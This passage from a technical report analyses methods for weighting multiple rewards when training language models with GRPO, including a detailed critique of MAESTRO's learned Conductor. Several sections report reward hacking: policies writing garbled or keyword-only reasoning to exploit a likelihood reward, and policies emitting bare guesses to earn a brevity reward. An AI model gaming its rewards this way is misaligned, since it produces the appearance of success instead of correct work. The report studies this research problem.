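The highest target gave the best result, 0.435 against 0.358 for the weighted sum, but somewhat reduced conciseness. The covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At these settings, COVER hardly reacts to the covariance and mostly follows a schedule of increasing weight on accuracy. A fixed high weight on accuracy might have worked as well.

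Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights on IFEval. Fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave scores of 0.676 for instruction following and 0.764 for helpfulness, while COVER gave 0.714 and 0.729. The timing of the weight changes seems to matter, but it raised instruction following and lowered helpfulness instead of improving both.

Where the objectives already improved together, COVER did little harm. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ended at 83.0% accuracy against 84.8% for the weighted sum, with slightly better conciseness. On a programming test, the pass rate fell 9 points instead of 14. On a summarisation task, COVER did not stop the summaries from shrinking to about four tokens. Their overlap with the wording of the reference summaries fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight had risen much. A target of 0.10 worked most reliably with Qwen2.5-7B,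 and developers would have to search for a suitable target for each model.

### Weights that follow progress

DynaOpt, which researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2024, was an early method for changing reward weights while a language model trains. The researchers used it to train a model to write the reflective replies that counsellors use, with separate rewards for reflection, fluency and coherence. DynaOpt chooses the weights with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results. The options are to raise the weight of one reward or to leave the weights unchanged, and the bandit comes to favour the choices that led to higher rewards. Each choice applies to every prompt for a whole stage of training.

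Dynamic reward weighting, a 2025 method by Lu and colleagues, has two versions. The first is for developers who already know what weights they want. After every update, it tests the policy on held-out problems and checks whether the result extends the Pareto front of all policies so far. It measures this by hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of all outcomes that at least one of these policies matches or beats.

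Suppose earlier policies reached 0.8 on accuracy with 0.4 on clarity, and 0.5 with 0.7. Together they cover an area of 0.47. A new policy with 0.7 and 0.6 raises the area to 0.51, a contribution of 0.04. The method then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(contribution)

which is 0.56 here, and 0.5 for a policy that adds nothing. Steps after a success therefore count for more.

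This factor applies equally to every reward, so the balance between objectives stays the same. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because multiplying all rewards in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Lu and colleagues nonetheless report differences with GRPO. With extra weight on accuracy, for example, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and its responses shrank from 701 tokens to 619. Unless their version of GRPO differs from the standard one, those differences are due to chance, so other gains of that size are hard to trust.

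The second version does change the weights. At each step it computes the gradient g_i of every objective, meaning the direction in which the parameters would have to move to improve it, and updates the weights by

new w_i ∝ w_i × exp(c × I_i), where I_i = g_i · (g_1 + … + g_K)

The dot product I_i is large if objective i still has a steep gradient, or if improving it would also improve the others. In a simplified example, three objectives have equal weights and the model has two parameters. If the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (0, −0.5) for conciseness, the values of I are 6, 3.5 and −0.25. With c = 0.1, the weights become 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23.

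During training, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. This is consistent with the policy learning to shorten its responses quickly but needing longer to learn to solve harder problems. With GRPO and the adjusted weights, Qwen3-8B reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens with equal fixed weights. But in the experiments with the first version, which used a different learning-rate schedule, equal fixed weights gave 83.2% with 687 tokens. Much of the reduction in tokens could therefore come from a better schedule.

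Results on other models are weaker. Lu and colleagues saw limited gains on versions of Ministral and Llama whose accuracy fell whenever their responses became shorter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and Jiang found that this version and the weighted sum reached almost the same final accuracy, 36.1% and 35.9% respectively.

Computing the separate gradients also slows training. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that training steps took 159 to 189% longer with two rewards. Lu and colleagues reduced this overhead in their own experiments by using gradients from only the middle layers of the network.

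### Weights from cheaper statistics

Several methods from 2026 avoid computing the extra gradients by using statistics of the rewards, which GRPO has to collect anyway. They differ in which statistic they use.

**Variance.** Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each reward's weight by its standard deviation within the group, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. They describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. But w_k σ_k is already the weight that acts in GRPO. Written out, DVAO's advantage is

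Σ_k w_k σ_k A_k / Σ_k w_k σ_k

which differs from GRPO's only in the number it divides by. In the table of four answers, DVAO multiplies every GRPO advantage by 0.75, so A still loses to D. What changes is the size of the update for the whole group. If the rewards all rank the responses alike, DVAO matches GRPO, and the more they disagree, the smaller the update becomes.

DVAO may still be useful. On mathematics problems with a length limit, Qwen3-4B trained with DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy, with 99.9% of responses within the limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% when trained with GRPO on the weighted sum of rewards.

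**Correlation.** *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's numerator but changes the denominator. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so one reward on a large scale can determine the denominator almost alone. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and divides by the square root of their sum. As in DVAO, the balance between the rewards stays the same within each group. Unlike GRPO, CorrGRPO makes larger updates for groups whose scores differ more, so a group whose scores differ by only hundredths of a point has little effect.

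Hu and colleagues trained programming models with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing all tests and running fast. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 LeetCode problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% when trained with GRPO. The average over four programming tests rose from 47.3% to 51.5%.

To handle disagreement between rewards, *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from GDPO's separate advantages and drops every response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. It also shrinks the update for a prompt in proportion to the share of responses dropped. A softer version keeps a response if its advantages don't cancel too much. With the four ibuprofen answers, the strict version drops A and D, so the model learns only that B is better than C.

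This makes training less noisy when the objectives can improve together, but A and D are the answers for which the weights matter. The method avoids the trade-off rather than resolving it. If every answer in a group is either accurate or short, but never both, the policy learns nothing from that group.

The researchers tested GD²PO on helpfulness and safety, where such disagreements persisted throughout training. Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 5.70 with GD²PO, compared with 5.60 with GDPO. The researchers calculated these scores with the same reward models they had used in training, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the policy had learned to exploit those models.

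SAW gives more weight to objectives the policy has not yet learned. In tool calling, He and colleagues found that correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while format was only starting to improve. Once nearly all responses get the same score, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GDPO enlarges them to match those in other rewards. SAW therefore sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean.

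For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share p of responses earn, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p) / p). It is 3 when 10% of responses succeed, 1 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do, so an objective loses weight as the policy gets better at it. But an objective that the policy can't learn keeps its high weight, even if its few successes are luck. The coefficient also depends on where the reward scale starts. He et al. have to shift the correctness scores, which can be negative, before they can use it.

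SAW added less than 3% to the time per step. With GRPO, it raised the tool-calling accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 32.6% to 33.5%, about the same as the much slower gradient method. On a summarisation task, the total score rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. These accuracies and scores are averages over four evaluations of each model, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

### How well GDPO's gains repeat

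All four of these studies also tested GDPO, which gives a better idea of its value than its own results do. In this table, GRPO means GRPO on a sum of the rewards:

| Study | Model and task | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GDPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, GD²PO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling, three rewards | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, GD²PO | Llama-3.1-8B, tool calling, two rewards | 57.1% | 55.4% |
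| He and colleagues, SAW | Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, CorrGRPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DVAO | Qwen2.5-7B, tool calling | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DVAO | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 39.0% | 13.4% |

GDPO is usually a point or two ahead, sometimes slightly behind, and in one case far behind. In that case the policy kept nearly all its responses within the length limit but solved fewer problems than before training. When Jiang and colleagues also ran GDPO without its final normalisation across the batch, accuracy was 38.8%. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-7B, omitting this step lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 44.3%. Liu and colleagues had introduced the step to make training more stable, so its effect seems to depend on the task or on details of the implementation.

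## How MAESTRO learns reward weights for each response

DynaOpt and dynamic reward weighting change the weights during training, but at any given step they use the same weights for every prompt. A physics question and a short story may need different weights, since a surprising choice of words can improve a story but ruin a derivation. MAESTRO, by Zhao and colleagues, trains a small network called the Conductor to choose the weights separately for each response. In their tests, MAESTRO scored higher than equal or random weights on all seven datasets.

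The M in MAESTRO stands for meta-learning, which here means learning the reward that another learner trains on. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018) use the term differently in *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots under many random sets of reward weights, so that a few more updates would adapt them to any new set supplied to them. MAESTRO's Conductor instead learns the weights.

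### Two levels of learning

In MAESTRO, the policy learns to write responses that score well under the current weights, and the Conductor learns which weights to choose. Mathematicians call this structure bi-level optimisation. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces it to von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a leader who makes decisions and a follower who responds to them.

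Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, define the version for reinforcement learning. Written as a maximisation, it is

choose x to maximise F(x, π*(x)), where π*(x) is the policy that earns the most reward under r_x

Here x sets the reward r_x, and F measures how good the resulting policy is. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the best policy gives the short answer when accuracy, clarity and brevity have equal weights, and the careful answer when accuracy has a weight of 0.8. If F is the doctors' rating, and doctors rate the careful answer 9 and the short one 5, the outer level should choose the weight of 0.8, although the policy never trains on the rating itself.

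Solving this exactly would require fully training a policy for every set of weights. Two policies can also tie, as the leaflet and the single line did when completeness and readability had equal weights, and then F depends on which one training produces. Zeng and colleagues break ties by choosing the most random policy. They update x and the policy in the same loop, with x changing more slowly, and prove that this converges to a point where, to a first approximation, no small change in x improves F. The guarantee is weak because the amount of data in their bound grows about a thousandfold each time the allowed error halves.

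*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes a similar way to learn a reward for Atari games. The policy trains on the game score plus a learned bonus. After each update, the method calculates how a small change in the bonus would have changed the policy and how that would have affected the game score, then adjusts the bonus to raise the score. This improved performance on most of the tests. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) uses the term meta-gradients for gradients like these, which pass through the inner learner's training.

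These methods all have a fixed measure of success at the outer level. For Zheng and colleagues it is the game score, and for Benechehab and colleagues it is the probability that the trained model gives to real data. MAESTRO has no such measure. Zhao and colleagues train the Conductor to maximise

J = E[Â(x, y; w)]

where Â is the group-relative advantage of response y to prompt x under the weights w. The Conductor's own choices determine those weights. GRPO also computes the advantage before it updates the policy, so the advantage cannot measure whether the update made the policy better.

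### One choice, one payoff

MAESTRO treats the choice of weights as a contextual bandit problem instead of using meta-gradients. Unlike the kind of bandit DynaOpt uses, a contextual bandit gets some information before each choice.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used this approach to choose articles for Yahoo's front page. Their algorithm receives a description of the user and the available articles, picks one article, and gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on a different article, so the algorithm has to try some articles whose appeal is uncertain, or it might miss popular ones. On over 33 million recorded events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

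In MAESTRO, the context is a prompt with one response, the options are the five rewards, and the payoff is the response's advantage. This bandit problem is harder than recommending news because a response's advantage depends on the choices made for the rest of its group, while a user's click doesn't depend on what the site shows other users. The payoffs also change as the policy learns, so a choice that worked early in training may not work later.

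### The five rewards

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning in the response, and y* a reference answer of L* tokens. The whole response has L tokens, and p_t(v) is the probability the policy gives to token v at position t. All five rewards lie between 0 and 1 after normalisation:

| Reward | Formula | Ranked within the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if reasoning and final answer are in the required format, otherwise 0 | no |
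| Likelihood | (1 / L*) × log p(y* given x and z) | yes |
| Entropy | (1 / L) × Σ_t Σ_v −p_t(v) log p_t(v) | yes |
| Length | 1 up to L_min tokens, 0 above L_max, and 1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min) in between | no |
| Preference | score from a pretrained reward model, normalised | not specified |

The likelihood reward is high if the response's reasoning makes the reference answer easy to predict. Suppose the reference answer has four tokens. After one response's reasoning, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, for an average log-probability of −0.48. After a second response's reasoning, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.12, so the second response ranks higher. The formula does not include the response's own final answer, so a response could reason well, end with a wrong answer and still receive the full likelihood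 reward.

An earlier method, *NOVER* (2025), also used this kind of reward with GRPO. Computing it took only about 5% of NOVER's training time, because the model only has to read the reference answer, not generate text. *NOVER* gives no credit for likelihood unless the format is correct. In MAESTRO, format is one of five rewards, so a badly formatted response can make up for it with the other four.

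The likelihood reward requires a reference answer for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe MAESTRO as a method for open-ended tasks, but they removed prompts without a valid reference from the three general reasoning datasets. Their story-writing dataset also supplies a reference text for each prompt. A story can continue well in many ways, so reasoning that leads to a different good story may make the reference text less likely.

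The entropy reward favours responses in which many next tokens were plausible. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. High entropy can come from varied language or from the policy's uncertainty about the answer. The weights are never negative, so the Conductor can reduce this reward's influence but cannot reward a response for low entropy.

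The length reward is simpler. For example, it gives a 600-token response 0.8 when the limits are 500 and 1,000 tokens. A scalar model such as Skywork-Reward provides the preference reward. Zhao and colleagues write that this reward is never the dominant objective, yet it is one of the five that the Conductor can emphasise.

Ranking also affects how much a weight matters, because a reward's influence in GRPO depends on its spread within the group. *NOVER* ranks five responses and gives them rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which always have a standard deviation of 0.28. If MAESTRO ranks responses the same way, likelihood and entropy have equal influence at equal weights in every group without ties. Format has no influence when all five responses pass. The drawback of ranking is that five almost identical likelihoods get the same spread of rewards as five very different ones.

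### One training step

A training step for one prompt goes as follows:

1. The policy writes five responses.
2. For each response, MAESTRO takes the policy's last hidden state h, the list of numbers that its final layer produces after processing the whole prompt and response.
3. The Conductor applies a linear layer to h, which gives a score α_k for each reward k. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities: π(k given h) = exp(α_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(α_j / τ). The temperature τ starts at 1 and changes during training. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest scores.
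4. MAESTRO samples one reward to emphasise for each response, using these probabilities.
5. The choice determines the weights, and the weighted sum of the five rewards gives the response's total reward. GRPO then computes the five advantages.
6. GRPO updates the policy.
7. MAESTRO stores h, the choice and the advantage for each response. It updates the Conductor from the stored data every three steps, or every six for story writing.

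The hidden state of Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, has 4,096 numbers, so the Conductor has only about 20,000 parameters. The Conductor relies on the policy's hidden state already encoding the kind of task in the prompt and the kind of response the policy has written.

Zhao and colleagues give no formula for turning the sampled choice into weights. They write only that each choice emphasises one reward and produces a set of weights that add up to 1. For illustration, suppose the chosen reward gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each:

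| Response | Format | Likelihood | Entropy | Length | Preference | Emphasis | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | preference | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | length | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | entropy | 0.56 | −0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | length | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | likelihood | 0.42 | −1.57 |

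The missing formula matters because response D would have the highest total in the group if the chosen reward got all the weight, even though D fails the format check and scores low on everything but length.

After training, the Conductor uses its five probabilities directly as weights instead of sampling a choice. The finished policy needs no rewards to answer users, so these weights are useful only for scoring responses or studying what the Conductor has learned.

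### How the Conductor learns from its choices

The Conductor's parameters φ change in the direction of

(1 / NG) × Σ_i Σ_j [Â_ij ∇ log π(a_ij given h_ij) + λ ∇H(π(· given h_ij))]

where N is the number of prompts in the stored data, G the number of responses to each, a_ij the choice for response j to prompt i, and ∇ the gradient with respect to φ. The first term makes a choice more probable in similar contexts if the response had a positive advantage, and less probable if it had a negative one. This is the basic policy gradient rule, applied to a choice of reward instead of a choice of token.

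For a single response, this term changes the score α_k in proportion to

Â × (1[a = k] − π_k)

where 1[a = k] is 1 if the Conductor chose reward k and 0 otherwise. Suppose all five rewards start with a probability of 0.2. Response A has an advantage of 1.32 and its emphasis was preference, so it pushes the score for preference up by 1.32 × 0.8 = 1.06 and each of the others down by 0.26.

In the second term, H is the entropy of the Conductor's probabilities, which is separate from the entropy reward for the policy's text. H is largest, at 1.61, when all five choices are equally likely, so the term keeps the Conductor from settling on one reward too early. The term's strength, λ, is 0.001. MAESTRO also gives every reward a probability of at least about 0.0001.

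The update treats each advantage as a fixed number and does not calculate how the choice of weights changed the policy. Zhao and colleagues also tried training both networks together by backpropagating through GRPO, but this gave worse results. They attribute this to noise in individual updates, which the stored data help average out.

Like the critic in PPO, the Conductor is an extra network that helps to train a policy, but it helps to set rewards rather than predict them. A critic learns by reducing the error in its predictions. If it predicts a reward of 0.6 and response A earns 0.84, A gets an advantage of 0.24. The Conductor helps to determine whether A earns 0.84 or some other amount, and the group's mean provides the expected reward. A badly trained Conductor therefore changes what the policy learns to do, whereas an inaccurate critic mainly makes training slower and noisier.

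### Why each response gets its own choice

The Conductor could not learn from its choices if it made one per prompt, based on the prompt alone, and applied it to all five responses in the group. This approach would seem simpler, and it would hold every response to the same standard.

Suppose it makes one choice a for prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(a given x) is then the same for every response and moves outside the sum:

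Σ_j Â_j ∇ log π(a given x) = ∇ log π(a given x) × Σ_j Â_j

Advantages are scaled differences from the group's mean, and such differences always add up to zero, so

Σ_j Â_j = (Σ_j R_j − G × mean) / standard deviation = 0

The first term of the Conductor's gradient therefore disappears, whichever reward it emphasised. If the Conductor had emphasised length for all five responses in the table, their advantages would have been 0.91, 0.10, 1.07, −0.39 and −1.69, which add up to zero. Emphasising likelihood would give different advantages with the same sum, so the Conductor could not learn from them which choice is better. Only the entropy term would remain, and it pushes the Conductor towards equal probabilities.

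The cancellation is exact only if the Conductor's input is the same for the whole group. In MAESTRO, that input is a hidden state that includes the response, so a shared choice would still leave some gradient. The gradient would make that choice more probable for responses like the winners and less probable for those like the losers. This could teach the Conductor to tell good responses from bad ones, but not which reward suits the prompt.

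With separate choices, the gradients differ even if the Conductor's input does not. Responses with the same choice now share a gradient, so the sum becomes

Σ_k (sum of the advantages of responses with choice k) × ∇ log π(k given x)

In the table, these sums are 1.32 for preference, 0.85 for length, −0.60 for entropy, −1.57 for likelihood and 0 for format, which the Conductor did not choose. They still add up to zero, but each now multiplies a different gradient. The Conductor becomes more likely to emphasise preference and length, and less likely to emphasise entropy and likelihood.

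A network can learn weights shared by all the responses in a group if the learning signal comes from outside the group. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a network with 609 parameters that takes all the scores for one prompt and produces one set of weights for all the responses. Training compares the ranking these weights produce with a reference ranking, which here came from known weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. MAESTRO needs no reference ranking, but it has to vary the weights within a group to learn them.

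GRPO therefore compares responses scored by different standards, which unified criteria are meant to prevent. Response C scores at least as high as D on every reward and higher on four of them, so no shared set of weights could put D ahead. When the weights are chosen separately for each response, D gets an advantage of 0.22 and C one of −0.60, and the policy moves towards D, which has the wrong format. While the Conductor chooses at random, such reversals are noise that averages out over many groups. If it learns to emphasise length for responses like D and entropy for responses like C, the same reversal recurs and the policy learns from it.

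## Whether MAESTRO's learning signal finds the right trade-off

Choosing separate weights for each response can favour the wrong one, yet the policies that Zhao and colleagues trained with MAESTRO scored well. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven datasets, one at a time. Natural Reasoning, GeneralThoughts and WebInstruct contain reasoning questions from many subjects. ToMBench and EmoBench test whether a model understands what people think and feel. For SS-GEN, the model writes short stories that explain social situations to autistic children, and for OPUS-Books it translates passages from books.

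Larger language models judged all the answers, with no human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the stories and translations, and Qwen3-235B judged everything else. Each answer was judged three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges were prompted to decide whether an answer was correct or, for a story, whether it was good and complete, so each score is the percentage of answers that passed.

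Two controls use the same five rewards as MAESTRO, one with equal weights and the other with new random weights for each response. Zhao and colleagues also trained policies in three simpler ways: to imitate the reference answers, to earn mainly the likelihood reward (as in *NOVER*), and to earn a reward for confident (low-entropy) predictions.

| Dataset | Imitation | Likelihood | Low entropy | Equal weights | Random weights | MAESTRO |
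|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | | |
| Natural Reasoning | 26.0 | 46.9 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| GeneralThoughts | 34.7 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 35.7 | 68.1 |
| WebInstruct | 34.6 | 42.7 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| SS-GEN | 68.7 | 77.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| ToMBench | 46.9 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| EmoBench | 46.1 | 42.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 42.2 | 47.7 |
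| OPUS-Books | 5.5 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| Natural Reasoning | 13.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| GeneralThoughts | 19.9 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| WebInstruct | 18.4 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| SS-GEN | 33.5 | 36.8 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| ToMBench | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| EmoBench | 34.4 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 44.5 |
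| OPUS-Books | 3.9 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

MAESTRO scores highest in all 14 comparisons. Many of its leads are small, but leading in all 14 would be very unlikely if it were no better than the other methods.

### Wide and narrow margins

MAESTRO's widest lead is with Qwen3-8B on ToMBench, where it scored 71.9% against 65.3% for random weights. Since MAESTRO follows the data splits of *NOVER*, about 616 of 857 answers passed instead of 560. On WebInstruct, MAESTRO beat low-entropy training by 43.5% to 43.4%, or one answer in 1,000. Qwen3-8B's lead on GeneralThoughts and Llama's leads on WebInstruct and EmoBench are also one answer each.

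A second training run could easily change the result by more than that. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer the question about error bars in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* by citing the judge's majority votes. Voting reduces errors in judging but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

The two controls suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. Random weights average out to equal weights, so the two controls should give broadly similar results. With Qwen3-8B, however, random weights did 27 points better than equal weights on ToMBench and 31 points worse on GeneralThoughts. The random-weights policy scored 35.7% on GeneralThoughts, barely more than the untrained model's 34.0%, so that run may have failed. MAESTRO's largest gains over its controls are both over the weaker control: 34 points over equal weights on ToMBench and 32 points over random weights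 on GeneralThoughts.

The ToMBench scores may also depend heavily on whether the policy finishes its answers. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often reasoned at such length that its answers were cut off or broke the required format. They told the model, under every method, to reason in fewer than five sentences. The untrained model still scored only 5.7%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.2% in the *NOVER* experiments. A policy could therefore gain many points on ToMBench by learning to finish within the limit, without understanding people any better.

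### A single judge does almost as well

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the five rewards with a single judge, Qwen3-32B, which used the question and the reference answer to score each of the policy's responses from 0 to 1. They then ranked the responses in each group by score.

| Dataset | MAESTRO | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| SS-GEN | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| WebInstruct | 43.5 | 43.3 |

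The differences are seven answers, three stories and two answers. This judge was an ordinary language model that gave a score without first writing an assessment. A judge trained for the task, such as CE-RM, might have done better.

MAESTRO's advantage over a judge may therefore be mainly that it takes less compute, but the published training times only compare runs with and without the Conductor. On SS-GEN, the Conductor cut training time from 6 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes (20.1%). On WebInstruct, it increased training time by 4.0%. On ToMBench, it increased training time from 73 to 78 minutes. Zhao and colleagues report this as a 6.7% increase, but their times imply 7.2%.

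The Conductor needs little computation, because most of the training time goes into generating responses. Zhao and colleagues attribute the time saved on SS-GEN to shorter stories. If that is the reason, a higher fixed weight on the length reward might save as much time.

### Changing parts of the method

In further tests with Qwen3-8B, Zhao and colleagues changed one part of MAESTRO at a time. A dash means that they did not report a result:

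| Version | Natural Reasoning | SS-GEN | WebInstruct | ToMBench | GeneralThoughts | OPUS-Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.2 | 92.5 | 43.5 | 71.9 | 68.1 | 12.6 |
| Conductor reads the first layer | – | 91.3 | – | 69.9 | 64.2 | 12.6 |
| Conductor reads the middle layer | – | 88.8 | – | 64.4 | 63.2 | 11.1 |
| No entropy term for the Conductor | 48.4 | 91.7 | 42.5 | – | – | – |
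| Extra pairwise term for the Conductor | 49.5 | 91.7 | 42.0 | – | – | – |
| Conductor and policy trained jointly | 50.0 | 80.7 | – | 68.5 | – | – |

Joint training lowered the score most on SS-GEN, where it fell by 12 points, to well below the 90.6% for equal weights. This supports updating the Conductor separately, from stored advantages.

The effect of the entropy term is harder to explain, because the term is tiny compared with the advantages, yet removing it lowered the Natural Reasoning score by 4.8 points. The term may keep the Conductor exploring, or the difference may partly be variation between runs. With either change to the Conductor's training objective, MAESTRO also scored below low-entropy training on Natural Reasoning and WebInstruct.

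### Learning per prompt or per dataset

The argument for MAESTRO has three premises: the best weights differ between prompts, the policy's hidden state shows how they differ, and a higher advantage indicates better weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested the Conductor with hidden states from different layers. They argue that the last layer works best because a model's understanding of a task forms in its upper layers. If so, the middle layer should also beat the first, but the first did better than the middle on all four datasets and tied with the last on OPUS-Books. After only one layer, a model has had little chance to combine information from across the text, so the Conductor may not need much understanding of the prompt to choose useful weights.

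Because each run uses a single dataset, the Conductor could learn to favour entropy in a run on stories and likelihood in a run on reasoning questions without using the individual prompts. Its linear layer includes a constant for each reward, which is enough to store one set of weights.

Showing that prompts need their own weights would require MAESTRO to beat the best fixed weights for each dataset. Zhao and colleagues compared it only with untuned equal and random weights, so their results can't separate the benefit of learning weights for each prompt from that of learning them for each dataset. On WebInstruct, training mainly on the likelihood reward scored 42.7%, only 0.8 points below MAESTRO. On ToMBench the same method was 16 points behind, but a different fixed combination might have done better.

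A fair comparison would also include fixed weights with conditions on when a response can earn each reward. In the original *NOVER* experiments, policies trained only on format and likelihood learned to exploit the likelihood reward. Some wrote endless garbled reasoning, and others reduced their reasoning to a keyword, such as the name of the subject. Training became stable after *NOVER* withheld all other rewards from badly formatted responses, added a reward for reasoning that was both shorter and better, and regularly updated the copy of the policy that computes the likelihood. All three rewards had a weight of 1.

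Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how much such a condition can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, and counted the problems it solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
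| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 tokens |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

With equal weights, the policy learned to write only a guess. Lowering the weight on brevity to 0.1 did not help, but the condition prevented most of the damage. Equal weights can therefore be a very weak control, and a simple fixed rule might close much of the gap that MAESTRO closes with a learned network.

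### When a high advantage marks an easy reward

No replication or critique of MAESTRO seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports good results for a different method with the same name, which trains a model to follow preferences stated in the prompt. The following objection is this report's own analysis, based on the Conductor's update rule.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, all in the correct format, so each has a format reward of 1. Their likelihood rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. To keep the example simple, the Conductor chooses between these two rewards and gives the chosen one all the weight:

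| Response | Format | Likelihood | Choice | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | format | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | likelihood | 1/3 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | format | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | likelihood | 1 | 0.58 |

Only the likelihood reward distinguishes between these responses, so the policy can learn only from that reward. But the advantages add up to 1.15 for the format choices and −1.15 for the likelihood choices. If its input is about the same for all four responses, the Conductor becomes more likely to choose format. The policy also becomes more likely to produce response 1, which has the worst reasoning, and less likely to produce response 2.

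This result doesn't depend on an unlucky draw. Of the 16 ways to assign the two choices to the four responses, 13 move the Conductor towards format, three leave it unchanged, and none move it towards likelihood. If all 16 are equally likely, the format choices have an average total advantage of 1.13. With weights of 0.6 for the chosen reward and 0.4 for the other, some assignments favour likelihood, but format's average is still positive, at 0.27.

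Choosing format gives the Conductor its highest reward. But if it chooses format every time, all four responses score 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that chooses between one behaviour that always earns an easy reward and another that earns the main reward less reliably. GRPO that treats the rewards equally trains the policy to always choose the first, even if it starts out preferring the second. The proof relies on a response's advantage never falling when its own reward rises. The Conductor moves towards format for the same reason, because format gives every response in the example at least as much reward as likelihood does.

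SAW, the method of He and colleagues, would do the opposite because it gives more weight to rewards with a wide relative spread. The format reward doesn't vary in this example, so likelihood would get all the weight.

### The reply that advantages sum to zero

Zhao and colleagues consider whether the Conductor might favour rewards on which the policy already scores well. Their main reply is that advantages in a group sum to zero, so the Conductor cannot gain by raising every response's total. They argue that it therefore has to find weights that separate good responses from bad ones.

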